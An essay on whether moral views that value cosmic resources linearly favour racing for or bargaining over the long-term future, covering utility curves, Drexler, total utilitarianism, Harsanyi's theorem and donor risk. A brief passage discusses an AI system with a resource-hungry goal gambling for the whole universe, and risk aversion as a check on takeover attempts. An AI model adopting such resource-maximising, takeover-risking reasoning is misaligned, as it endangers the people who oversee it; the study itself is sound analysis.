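# Linear valuation of cosmic resources and risk neutrality about the future

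## Sure shares, gambles and the value placed on resources

Linear valuation means valuing resources in proportion to their amount, so a hundred galaxies count for a hundred times as much as one. Hardly anyone values their own money this way, but some moral views do value resources linearly. The main example is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being over all lives, including future ones, because twice the matter and energy could support roughly twice as many good lives. Whether people value resources linearly rarely shows in daily life, but it becomes important when they bargain over the very long-term future, where the stakes could include most of the stars that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach.

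Researchers who study the strategic effects of AI take such bargaining seriously because of a possible intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI and capabilities climb very fast. Whoever leads at that point might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of nearly all future resources. Rivals who see this coming can race, with the winner taking nearly everything, or reach a settlement that guarantees each of them a share of future resources or influence. The usual argument for settling resembles the argument for buying insurance. A sure share is better than a gamble on the whole, because what the winner gains beyond a decent share matters less than what the loser gives up. For an actor with linear values, the extra gains do not matter less, so this argument does not apply.

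### What a gamble is worth

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) Both know that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage unless they make a deal, and they agree that each has a 50% chance of being the winner. The winner would hold 10,000 units and the loser would fall to 1. Under a deal, they could hold 5,000 units each.

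The simplest way to judge the race is by its expected value, found by multiplying each possible result by its probability and adding the products. Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954), reported that mathematicians had agreed on essentially this rule ever since they began to study risk. The race's expected value is 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 1, or 5,000.5 units.

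But a government can choose by comparing average numbers of units only if every unit matters equally to it. Economists and philosophers therefore use utility, a number that represents how good an outcome is for the person choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends. On this theory, a rational person takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average of utility. A resource has diminishing marginal utility if each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, so a graph of utility against resources gets flatter as it rises.

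Forethought assumes that both powers care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The base-10 logarithm has this property. Winning the race then has a utility of 4 (the logarithm of 10,000), losing has a utility of 0 (the logarithm of 1), and the race has an expected utility of 2. A sure holding of 100 units also has a utility of 2, so 100 units is the race's certainty equivalent, meaning the sure amount that someone finds as good as the gamble.

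That is a fiftieth of what each power would get from an even split. Each would rather have any guaranteed amount above 100 units, or 1% of the total, than race, so 1% is its reservation share, the smallest guaranteed share it would accept instead of racing. Both powers prefer any split between 1% and 99% to the race. Together they need only 200 units to be as well off as they would be racing, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over.

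The size of this gap depends on how sharply the utility curve bends and how little the loser keeps. With logarithmic utility and even odds, the certainty equivalent is the square root of the product of the two outcomes. If the loser had kept 100 units instead of 1, the certainty equivalent would have been 1,000 units, and each side would have refused any sure share smaller than a tenth of the total. A gentler curve also narrows the range. The table below applies three utility functions to the same race.

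| Utility function | Utility of winning | Utility of losing | Expected utility of the race | Certainty equivalent | Splits that suit both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm (base 10) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 100 units | 1% to 99% |
| Square root | 100 | 1 | 50.5 | about 2,550 units | about 25.5% to 74.5% |
| Linear | 10,000 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000.5 units | none |

In the last row, no split satisfies both sides, because each wants slightly more than half. Each falls short by half a unit only because the loser's 1 unit comes on top of the winner's 10,000, while the deal divides only 10,000. In practice, two powers that value resources linearly are indifferent between splitting the future and racing for it at even odds. This is a weak basis for a treaty, since a small drawback to negotiating, or a small doubt about whether the other side will keep its word, would make both prefer the race, unless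 the race has drawbacks of its own.

Linear and logarithmic actors differ more when the odds are uneven. In this example, a linear actor settles only if its guaranteed share is at least about equal to its chance of winning. A linear power with a 90% chance demands 90% of everything, and two linear powers have nothing to bargain over at any odds. A logarithmic power with a 90% chance settles for about 40%, and it prefers an even split to the race until its chance of winning passes 92.5%. Forethought calculates that two logarithmic powers have 60% of the total left to bargain over when one of them has a 90% chance, and nearly 9% when one has a 99% chance. The gains from bargaining shrink, on average, as the powers wait and learn who is ahead.

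An actor that prefers a sure share of resources and one that gambles for all of them may even want the same thing. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Anna Salamon, presenting joint work with Carl Shulman, imagined an AI system whose only goal is to make copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. Salamon pointed out that the system's choice depends on the maximum. If it is low, the system prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of the whole, because a trillionth is enough for all the copies it wants. Such an actor is satiable, meaning that a small part of the available resources almost fully meets its aims. If the maximum is about as many copies as the universe could hold, the system takes the 10% chance.

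### Two reasons to turn down a gamble

A person who prefers 5,000 units for certain to an even chance of 10,000 or nothing is risk-averse in resources. Someone who finds the two options equally good is risk-neutral in resources. Preferring the certain amount has at least two possible causes, and the preference alone does not reveal which applies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses coffee to illustrate two reasons for preferring a sure thing to a gamble. One person loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. Another enjoys the second cup as much as the first, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very valuable upside. Both choose one cup for certain over a coin toss between two cups and none. The gamble has no upside for the first person, because a second cup is worthless to them. The second person would value the extra cup fully, but not enough to risk getting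 none.

The first drinker has a curved utility function, which is how economists ordinarily explain caution. The second is risk-averse about value, giving extra weight to the worse outcome even after converting cups into value. Standard expected utility theory has no separate place for that attitude, so it can represent the second drinker only as someone who values the later cups less, which is false. Several philosophers have proposed alternatives. Lara Buchak's rule starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by a weight that may be lower than the improvement's probability. Suppose a power values resources linearly but gives a 50% chance of improvement a weight of only a quarter. The race is then worth 1 + 0.25 × 9,999 to it, or about 2,501 units, so it would accept a guaranteed quarter of the total instead, even though its values are still linear.

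A result proved by the economist Matthew Rabin, also set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives some reason to think that curved utility does not explain all the caution people show. If someone would refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110 however rich they were, and curvature alone explains the refusal, they must also refuse a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum. Few people are that cautious. Choices about larger gambles are no easier to interpret. Salamon mentions a question from the jurist Richard Posner, who offered people a choice between a guaranteed happy life in the United States and a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol years (a one followed by a hundred zeros). Most apparently chose the ordinary life. Their choice is consistent with thinking that so many extra years would add little, but also with thinking that the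 years would be wonderful and disliking a 90% chance of losing everything.

Someone who values resources linearly rejects the first drinker's reason for declining but can still accept the second's. So linear values alone do not commit anyone to gamble on the future, but they do when combined with expected utility theory or another rule that gives no extra weight to bad outcomes.

### Drexler's argument from abundance

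The best-known optimistic argument about AI and conflict over resources comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology. In a 2018 talk in London, and again in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), Drexler argued that the prospect of enormous growth gives people less reason to fight over who gets what. "Paretotopian" combines "utopian" with the name of the economist Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves someone better off and no one worse off.

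Drexler starts with two parties who each hold half of a fixed stock of resources, so anything one gains, the other loses. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other still ends up with under a third of what it had before. If the total grows by a factor of 1,000, a party left with only 10% of it holds 200 times its original stock. The argument so far is only about quantities, so it holds whatever the parties value.

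Drexler next claims that taking more than a reasonable share brings little benefit. In the talk, he said the difference between a reasonable share and everything is "not very large, in terms of utility". This claim relies on diminishing returns, which Drexler illustrates by measuring each party's gain by the logarithm of its resources. On that measure, a party that takes 90% instead of half more than doubles its gain in utility after growth of 50%, but adds only about 9% to it after thousandfold growth. If utility is linear in resources, taking 90% still adds 80% to the gain after thousandfold growth, and the extra amount the party gets is a thousand times what it would have been without growth.

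Drexler then argues that a party that tries to take everything provokes opposition and may lose what it has, so a small extra gain is not worth the attempt. The strength of this step also depends on the previous one, as the race between the two powers shows. If there is no growth, they are fighting over the 20 units they already hold, and the loser still falls back to 1. A logarithmic power then prefers the race to an even split only if its chance of winning is above 77%. With a prize of 10,000 units, the threshold rises to 92.5%, so abundance makes this power less willing to race. Abundance hardly affects a linear power's choice, since its threshold is 47% with no growth and 50% with the larger prize.

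In a later essay, *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler condensed the argument into a table of payoffs for two great powers. Each gets +95 if both cooperate. If one dominates, the winner gets +100 and the loser −100. With these payoffs, neither power should gamble on domination without a 97.5% chance of success. The threshold is this high almost entirely because the gap between 95 and 100 is so small, and Drexler bases that gap on the earlier argument about abundance. A linear valuer who valued the whole at 100 would value half at 50 and losing at about 0, since what the loser holds today is tiny compared with the resources at stake. The required chance of success would then fall to 50%.

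Drexler acknowledges some of these limits. A footnote to *Coercive Cooperation* says that the small gap assumes a concern with material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred land. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges that the desire for power over others remains a problem however rich everyone becomes. It also includes a criticism of the logarithmic model from the opposite direction. On that model, going from $100 million a year to $200 million is as good as going from $100,000 to $200,000, yet most people would care far more about the second change. So returns to personal consumption probably diminish faster than the logarithm implies, which helps Drexler's case.

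This seems true of most people. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests that risk aversion in resources is a large part of why humans so rarely try to take over the world, although moral scruples and a lack of opportunity must also explain much of it. But a person who has everything they want for themselves may still have a use for another galaxy if they aim to fill it with flourishing lives. For someone with that aim, only the warning about conflict in Drexler's argument still applies, because a war that destroyed the resources would be a very large loss even to someone who values resources linearly.

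## Why aggregative ethics values cosmic resources in proportion to their amount

The aim of filling another galaxy with flourishing lives comes most naturally from aggregative consequentialism. People who hold this kind of view, total utilitarians among them, judge acts by their outcomes, and judge outcomes by adding up the good in them. To get from such a view to indifference between half the galaxies and an even chance of all of them takes five steps:

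1. An advanced civilisation could turn matter and energy into worthwhile lives, or into other things that are good in themselves, and it would be good to do so.
2. Whatever arrangement of resources does the most good in one place, the civilisation could repeat it elsewhere.
3. Each copy adds as much value as the one before.
4. A copy is worth no less for being far away or far in the future.
5. When outcomes are uncertain, the option with the higher expected value is better.

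The first four steps amount to linear valuation, and adding the fifth gives risk neutrality in resources. Most alternatives to total utilitarianism are incompatible with one of these steps but compatible with the others.

### Turning stars into lives

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quantified the first step. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed that it contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

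Bostrom also made an estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could host a life. If an average star could sustain 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would cost more than 10¹³ lives. (Bostrom's practical conclusion was that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed.)

The two estimates differ by a factor of about a quadrillion, so they are a poor guide to how many lives the future could hold. But a linear valuer bargaining over shares does not need to know the total, because each estimate is a number of lives per star multiplied by a number of stars. Half the stars therefore support half the lives under either estimate.

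A civilisation could reach a region much larger than one supercluster. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that a signal leaving Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years. The expansion of space puts everything beyond that permanently out of reach. Ord estimated that the region contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Expansion removes about three galaxies from it each year, or one part in 5 billion.

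These are upper limits. The volume a civilisation can reach grows with the cube of the speed of its ships, so ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter. About 98% of that matter is dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either.

The argument also applies to goods other than pleasure or well-being as utilitarians usually understand it. Bostrom noted that it works equally well for someone who values noble character, meaningful relationships or the appreciation of beauty, provided that they add these goods up across people and do not discount them over time. A religious movement that valued each additional temple as much as the last would also be a linear valuer.

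Person-affecting views are a greater challenge to this step, because they deny that creating new lives is good in itself. On these views, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Southan notes, in a summary of Andreas Mogensen's *Staking our future*, that the issue remains controversial. If only people alive today count, a galaxy is worth only what it can do for them, which may not be much. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means. But he also thought that future technology might convert resources into vastly longer lives and greater mental powers, and saw no clear reason why the value of these must fall off sharply. A person-affecting view therefore makes diminishing returns likely but not certain.

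The value of securing galaxies also depends on what a rival would do with them. If the rival would fill them with about as many people as we would, but give those people worse lives, the choice is about how well a large future population lives. Many person-affecting views agree with total utilitarianism about such choices. Someone with such a view could therefore value each additional galaxy as much as the last, even though they see no value in populating an empty one.

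### Why a copy counts as much as the original

In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill connect the second and third steps to separability. A view is separable in resources if each parcel of space and time contributes to the value of the world independently of what happens in the others. Linear views have this property at large scales, and Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only linear views do.

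Suppose that a civilisation controls many similar regions and puts each to its best use. If the value of one region does not depend on the others, each region adds the same value, v. The value of n regions is then n × v, which is proportional to the number of regions. If total value is not proportional to the number of regions, the value of what happens in some region must depend on what happens elsewhere.

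The physics of the far future makes such dependence hard to defend. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, expansion will cut off the Milky Way and its close neighbours from all other galaxies, and that other groups of galaxies will become isolated around the same time. Most of the time available for living would come after that. Someone who thinks the last galaxy matters less than the first must say that a happy life there is worth less because of happy lives elsewhere, even though the person living it could never see or affect them.

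The second step is an empirical claim that holds only approximately. Half a planet may support much less than half a civilisation, and a larger economy gains from specialisation and trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that these effects level off at very large scales. The distribution of matter also gives the claim some support. Matter is spread fairly evenly over distances above about 300 million light years, so two regions larger than that contain similar mixtures of stars and gas.

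If value is separable, the best possible future consists of one arrangement repeated as many times as resources allow. That arrangement could be a planet with a long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Many people find this prospect bleak, possibly because they value variety. The ten-billionth copy of a civilisation adds no variety, so someone who values it rejects the third step, at least in part.

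Bostrom answered that a view need not be perfectly aggregative. Even if variety is one component of the good and has diminishing returns, losing a large number of potential lives is still a very large loss as long as some other significant component adds up across lives. This is enough to show that the stakes are astronomical, as Bostrom intended, but it does not commit someone who holds such a view to gambling.

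Suppose that variety accounts for a tenth of the value of a fully settled universe, and that a tiny share of the galaxies secures nearly all of that tenth. The other nine tenths grow in proportion to resources. Half the galaxies are then worth 55% of the whole. If the loser of a race gets nothing of value, an even chance of winning is worth 50% of the whole, and the reservation share is about 44%. If variety instead accounts for half the value, half the galaxies are worth 75% of the whole, and even a tiny share is worth about as much as the race. This person therefore resembles a linear valuer less when variety accounts for more of the value.

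Average utilitarians, who rank outcomes by average well-being, reject the third step outright. For them, a second galaxy of equally happy people adds nothing to the first. It would seem to follow that they should settle for a small share, but this depends on who else is in the average:

- If the rival would leave its galaxies empty, any share that supports an excellent society gives the same average as the whole, so a small share is enough.
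- If the rival would fill its galaxies just as densely with less happy people, the average is a mixture of the two levels of well-being, weighted by each side's share. It rises in a straight line as one's own share grows.
- If the universe already contains a vast number of people elsewhere, adding a comparatively small number, n, changes the average by an amount nearly proportional to n. An average utilitarian who counts everyone in the universe would then behave almost exactly like a linear valuer, as long as the new lives are better than the existing average.

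The last case also illustrates a drawback of the average view, which makes the value of creating a happy person depend on how well distant strangers are doing. Views on which moral value has an upper limit also reject the third step. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point about the views that apply this limit to the universe as a whole.

Other philosophers accept that the good adds up but deny that people always have a duty to promote the larger sum. On a non-aggregationist view, small benefits to many people cannot outweigh a large benefit to one. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, reply that this view would also excuse a Briton from fighting in the Second World War, since one more soldier makes a tiny expected difference to any particular person. They concede that their examples do not involve giving up a chance to save many identified people, the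 case in which the non-aggregationist intuition is strongest.

### Distance and delay

The fourth step requires impartiality about when and where people live. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, names Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Derek Parfit among those who defended it for time. Their opponents apply a positive rate of pure time preference, which means giving well-being less weight simply because it comes later. (Giving it less weight because it may never arrive is a different matter, and the probabilities in an expected value already allow for that.)

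Greaves and MacAskill report that moral philosophers almost universally favour a zero rate of pure time preference, but that economists are more divided. They cite a survey of specialists in which 38% agreed with a zero rate.

Even a low discount rate has extreme effects at cosmic scales. At 1% a year, one person's well-being today counts as much as that of about 21,000 equally well-off people a thousand years from now. After a million years, the ratio has more than 4,000 digits. Galaxies are typically millions of light years apart, and a civilisation travelling at the speed of light would need about 30 billion years to reach half of those within range. The number of galaxies it can reach grows no faster than the cube of its travel time, while their value shrinks exponentially, so at any constant positive rate the discount eventually outweighs the growth in number. Someone who discounts in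 this way might still value two nearby stars twice as much as one, but would place almost no value on the rest of the universe.

Bostrom's remark that "some degree of time-discounting" would leave the conclusion intact is therefore too broad. Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate "near-essential" and say that even a modest positive rate defeats their argument. They are right about any constant annual rate that economists would normally consider. Bostrom's claim can hold if the rate falls towards zero over time, or if the discount is a single reduction for everyone who is not yet alive. For example, counting all future people at half weight halves the value of every distant galaxy but leaves the galaxies' total value proportional to their number.

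### Harsanyi's theorem and the number of lives

A person can accept all four steps so far and still dislike gambling with value. The best-known argument for using expected value in ethics comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 proved a theorem about a planner choosing on behalf of a group. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises it, if every individual and the planner obey expected utility theory, and the planner respects the Pareto principle, then the planner must be a utilitarian. The Pareto principle requires the planner to be indifferent between two gambles when everyone is, and to prefer one when somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds the technical condition that every combination of individual utilities occurs in some possible outcome.

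To see why the theorem is plausible, suppose a planner must choose for two people between leaving both at a well-being of 49 and tossing a coin that will leave both at 100 or both at 0. Each person wants to maximise their own expected well-being, so both prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected well-being of 50. If the planner is cautious and values an outcome at the square root of total well-being, the sure option scores about 9.9 and the coin toss about 7.1, so the planner chooses the sure option even though both people prefer the coin toss. Harsanyi proved that a planner can avoid every conflict of this kind only by maximising the expected value of a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the planner also treats everyone alike, the weights are equal.

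*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) points out that one of Harsanyi's axioms forces the ethical attitude to risk to match the individual one exactly, and objects that someone acting for society should be more cautious than in their private affairs. This is a reasonable view of public office, but it requires overruling unanimous wishes, as in the example. Relaxing the Pareto principle slightly does not allow much more caution either, because a planner who violates it only a little must still use a rule close to a weighted sum (*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, 2025).

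A larger gap between the theorem and the race for cosmic resources is that Harsanyi assumes a fixed population, while winning a galaxy changes how many people will ever live. With a fixed population, total and average utilitarianism always rank outcomes the same way, because dividing every total by the same number does not change their order. The theorem therefore cannot favour one over the other. The Pareto principle also does not settle whether 10²⁰ good lives for certain are as good as an even chance of twice as many, because many of these people would exist under only one of the possible outcomes, and the principle does not determine whether existing is better for them than never existing.

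Later theorems fill this gap by adding assumptions about possible people. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas prove one result for constant populations and another for varying populations. In the second, if the comparisons that matter to individuals obey expected utility theory, society must rank options by expected total utility. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) also give separate results for the two cases in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*. They combine dominance, the idea that an option is better if it is better however the uncertainty turns out, with a similar condition across individuals.

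Other views besides total utilitarianism also lead to risk neutrality about the number of lives. Spears and Zuber's *Foundations of utilitarianism under risk and variable population* (2023) identifies an axiom that supports a broader family of views, on which a life adds value only if its well-being exceeds some critical level. Some of these views also give extra weight to the worse off. If all the lives are equally good and above the critical level, each still adds the same amount of value, so an even chance of 2n such lives is exactly as good as n for certain. Critics who think that adding happy people is morally neutral will reject the assumptions that theorems of this kind make about possible people, so the theorems give them no reason to change their minds.

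### Expected value in the case for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill make the most developed use of expected value in this area. They argue for strong longtermism, the claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. In a first version of the argument, they assume total utilitarianism and expected value, then multiply the number of future lives by the change in probability achievable with $100.

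They argue that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. The expected number is so high mainly because of the largest scenarios. They estimate that 10³⁶ people could live in the Milky Way if biological humans settled it, so even a 0.01% chance of this adds 10³² to the expected number. To avoid relying on such scenarios, they repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ lives and with 10¹⁴, a figure that assumes humanity never leaves Earth. The table gives their estimates of lives saved, or the equivalent in value, per $100.

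| Use of the money | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The benchmark is bednets against malaria, which save about 0.025 lives per $100 in the near term. Every option in the table does better than bednets on the two larger estimates of the future. On the smallest estimate, only AI safety does better, and it has the weakest evidence of any option. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion would prevent it in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise occur, but they acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists.

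They regard "fanaticism" as one of the most plausible ways for the argument to fail. Expected value favours a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion lives over saving a thousand for certain, although the gamble will almost surely save no one. To show that this is difficult to avoid, they cite a sequence of gambles constructed by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in which each step slightly lowers the chance of winning and greatly raises the prize. Anyone who prefers the sure thing to the last gamble must, at some step, refuse a slightly lower chance of winning, however much larger the prize. This problem is serious for a small donor whose gift changes the risk of extinction by one in ten billion. It is much less relevant to a power with a 50% chance of winning a race, which can reject bets on tiny probabilities and still gamble for all the resources.

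The case for strong longtermism also holds under assumptions that would stop a linear valuer from gambling. Greaves and MacAskill argue that risk aversion strengthens the case, because the money goes towards preventing catastrophes. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) likewise holds that strong longtermism requires neither risk neutrality nor total utilitarianism. In a race for resources, however, risk aversion about value is a reason to take the guaranteed share. So whether someone is a longtermist is weak evidence about whether they would prefer half the universe to an even chance of all of it.

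### Infinite universes

All of this assumes that the good in an outcome has a total. Nautilus' *Could the Universe Be Finite* explains that, on standard assumptions, including that we occupy no special place, there are infinitely many other galaxies. If infinitely many of them contain happy people, the universe already holds an infinite amount of good, and adding another galaxy of happy people does not change the total. If infinitely many lives are bad as well, there may be no total, because the sum can depend on the order in which one adds the lives. Bostrom set this possibility aside in a footnote, but allowed that it might force utilitarians to compromise on their refusal to discount.

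The natural fix is to ignore what no one can change and add up only the differences between options. Under the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy has a constant density and makes space expand ever faster, a civilisation from Earth can affect only a finite number of galaxies. The difference between gaining half of them and gaining all of them is then finite, so linear valuation applies to it. But this approach no longer ranks outcomes by their totals, so it needs a new principle to explain why the differences matter.

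The repair also depends on the physics. Ord notes that if dark energy weakened enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, there might be no limit to the number of galaxies within reach. Recent observations have made this question less settled. *ΛCDM* (2025), a paper named after the standard model of cosmology, reports that data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a large galaxy survey, combined with other measurements, favour varying dark energy at a significance of three to four standard deviations. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying, although in one of their models the universe would likely undergo a transition that may end in its collapse. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, show that the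 signal could be misleading. In their simulations, where dark energy is constant on average, one of 20 observers inferred values consistent with the survey's because matter is unevenly distributed.

Unlimited reach would not guarantee unlimited resources. Ord points out that most matter may decay before anyone arrives, and that other civilisations would eventually claim territory on every side. But any non-zero probability of an infinite good gives an option infinite expected value, so expected value could fail to distinguish between a tenth of the galaxies, half of them and an even chance of getting them all. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention one alternative, maximising the probability of producing infinite value. Someone with that goal would care about a larger share only insofar as it raised that probability, and might have no reason to value resources in proportion to their amount.

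## The case for gambling on the whole

If the resources within reach are finite, linear valuers who maximise expected value should gamble on winning all of them whenever their chance of success is greater than the share on offer. The race between the United States and China illustrated this general rule.

To derive this rule, suppose that racing costs nothing and that a future run by the rival is worth nothing. Let the whole be worth 1, let p be the chance of winning and let s be the guaranteed share. The race is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p, and the settlement is worth s. The linear valuer refuses any s below p, so its reservation share is p. (Giving the rival's future some value would lower the stakes without moving this threshold, since the rival would also run its own share under a settlement.)

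Suppose two rivals race for a pool of resources, the winner takes everything, and the race itself destroys nothing of value. Both value resources linearly, and they agree that the first will win with probability p. The first will then settle for no less than a share p, and the second for no less than 1 − p. These shares add up to 1, so only one split is acceptable to both. It gives each rival the same expected share as racing, so neither gains by settling.

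This is an exception to a well-known result in political science. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed that rational states almost always have some agreement that both prefer to fighting. In one example, two states are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. If fighting were free, each would need $50, and an even split would be the only possible deal. Fearon adds that both sides would still prefer a range of splits to a free war if both were risk-averse. Rivals who value resources linearly are risk-neutral, so if racing uses up no resources, they have neither reason to prefer a deal.

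The result holds only if both sides are linear. Suppose a linear power faces the logarithmic power from the earlier example, at even odds and with 10,000 units at stake. The linear power needs about 5,000 units to settle and the logarithmic power needs 100, which leaves about 4,900 to bargain over.

Two linear powers also have no reason to hurry into a deal, whereas Forethought advises cautious powers to make deals early. A linear power's reservation share, the smallest share it would accept, equals its current chance of winning. That is also the chance it expects, on average, to have tomorrow, so on average it loses nothing by waiting.

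Nothing so far favours a race over other ways of gambling. Two rivals who value resources linearly could draw lots for the whole, with chances of p and 1 − p, and each would find this as good as racing. If racing used up or destroyed any resources, the lottery would be better. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. But the loser would have to hand over everything after the draw, and it is hard to see who could enforce this.

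The derivation also assumes that a share of size s is worth exactly s, whatever the two sides might do together. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a possible exception. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might create a society whose members have both. If that society achieved 70% of the best possible value on each view, both sides would prefer it to a 50% chance of getting everything. But Forethought considers mutual gains "especially unlikely" between views that are linear and do not discount the future, because the most efficient way to produce value on each view is probably very specific. For example, if two groups want to fill the universe with worship of different gods, the same temple cannot serve both aims.

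### When both sides expect to win

Rivals often disagree about their odds of winning. Each linear power then demands a share equal to its own estimate of those odds, and no split satisfies both if the estimates add up to more than 100%. If each believes it has a 60% chance, together they demand 120% of the future.

Powers that value resources logarithmically can be far more overconfident and still reach a deal. If each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each will accept about 250 of the 10,000 units. Even if each thinks it has a 90% chance, they need only about 8,000 units between them.

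Fearon points out that only one probability can be true, so two rational states that both expect to win should realise that at least one of them is mistaken. Comparing evidence might correct the mistake, but states keep their capabilities secret and have an incentive to misrepresent them, which Fearon identifies as one of the two main reasons rational states fight. This incentive is especially direct between linear powers, because a power that persuades its rival to raise its estimate of the power's chance of winning by ten percentage points can claim another tenth of everything.

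### Donors who can afford to gamble

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, have made a similar argument about donations. In 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?* (2012), Carl Shulman considered a software engineer deciding whether to leave Google and start a company. Among American startups with venture capital, about two thirds of founding teams ended up with shares worth less than $1 million, but a few did so well that the average was $9.2 million. Someone with ordinary risk aversion who plans to spend the money on themselves would value this gamble at less than $1 million. A donor can value it much closer to the average, because each additional vaccine they buy protects another child. Shulman concluded that such a donor can often treat $1,000 as equal to a one-in-ten chance of $10,000, as long as the donations remain small compared with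 the cause's other funding.

Christiano (2013), in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, described the same argument as a "knee-jerk response" and then found a flaw in it. One donor's losses hardly matter if thousands of others keep giving, but most donors invest in the same markets and lose money at the same time. Tomasik (2013) illustrated the effect with a charity that prevents one unit of suffering per dollar on its first $100 million and 0.9 units per dollar after that. If a crash cuts its budget from $110 million to $90 million, an extra dollar prevents a full unit instead of 0.9. A dollar therefore does more good after a crash than in a boom, which gives even a tiny donor some reason for caution.

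Trammell's *Against much financial risk tolerance* illustrates the point with a billionaire who divides a fortune among 1,000 managers. If the whole fortune should be 60% in stocks, each manager should hold 60% in stocks, and none should take more risk just because their share is small. Effective altruism had its own example in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed. That same year, shares in Meta and Asana, the source of another major donor's wealth, lost most of their value.

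How cautious donors should be depends on how quickly returns diminish as total funding in a field grows. Economists measure this on a scale where 0 means linear returns and 1 means logarithmic returns, and most individuals are well above 1. Trammell cites an estimate of 0.375 for the kind of global health work recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, but thinks it is too low because it leaves out how other funding moves with the markets. A rougher estimate that includes this effect is at least 1 and perhaps over 3.

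Donors therefore disagree about how much risk to take. Christiano still favoured risky investments, because stocks have historically beaten safer assets by enough to attract even an investor with logarithmic utility. Tomasik thought altruists should be much closer to risk-neutral than most investors, but guessed that $1 billion would be worth at most about 300 to 500 times as much to him as $1 million, because good projects are hard to find. He would therefore need at least a 1 in 500 chance of the billion before giving up a sure million, whereas a donor who valued money linearly would need only 1 in 1,000. After FTX collapsed, Wiblin wrote in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion* (2022) that returns are "certainly not linear at large scales" and fall off sooner in small fields such as longtermism.

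This debate applies only imperfectly to a race for the universe. A small donor's returns are nearly constant because others provide most of the money. A power competing for the whole universe is not small in this way, so it needs the argument from separability instead. If that argument works, linear valuation is more plausible for galaxies than for charities, because donors run out of excellent projects but a civilisation can keep repeating its best one.

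One of Trammell's objections does apply to the race. Christiano had suggested that investors who want influence should maximise the share of the world's wealth they expect to control. Trammell replied that influence need not be proportional to that share, because people can make their most beneficial bargains first, so later ones achieve less. If a settlement leaves room for such bargains, a linear valuer could get more than a proportional amount of value from a modest share.

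### Doubling the world or losing it

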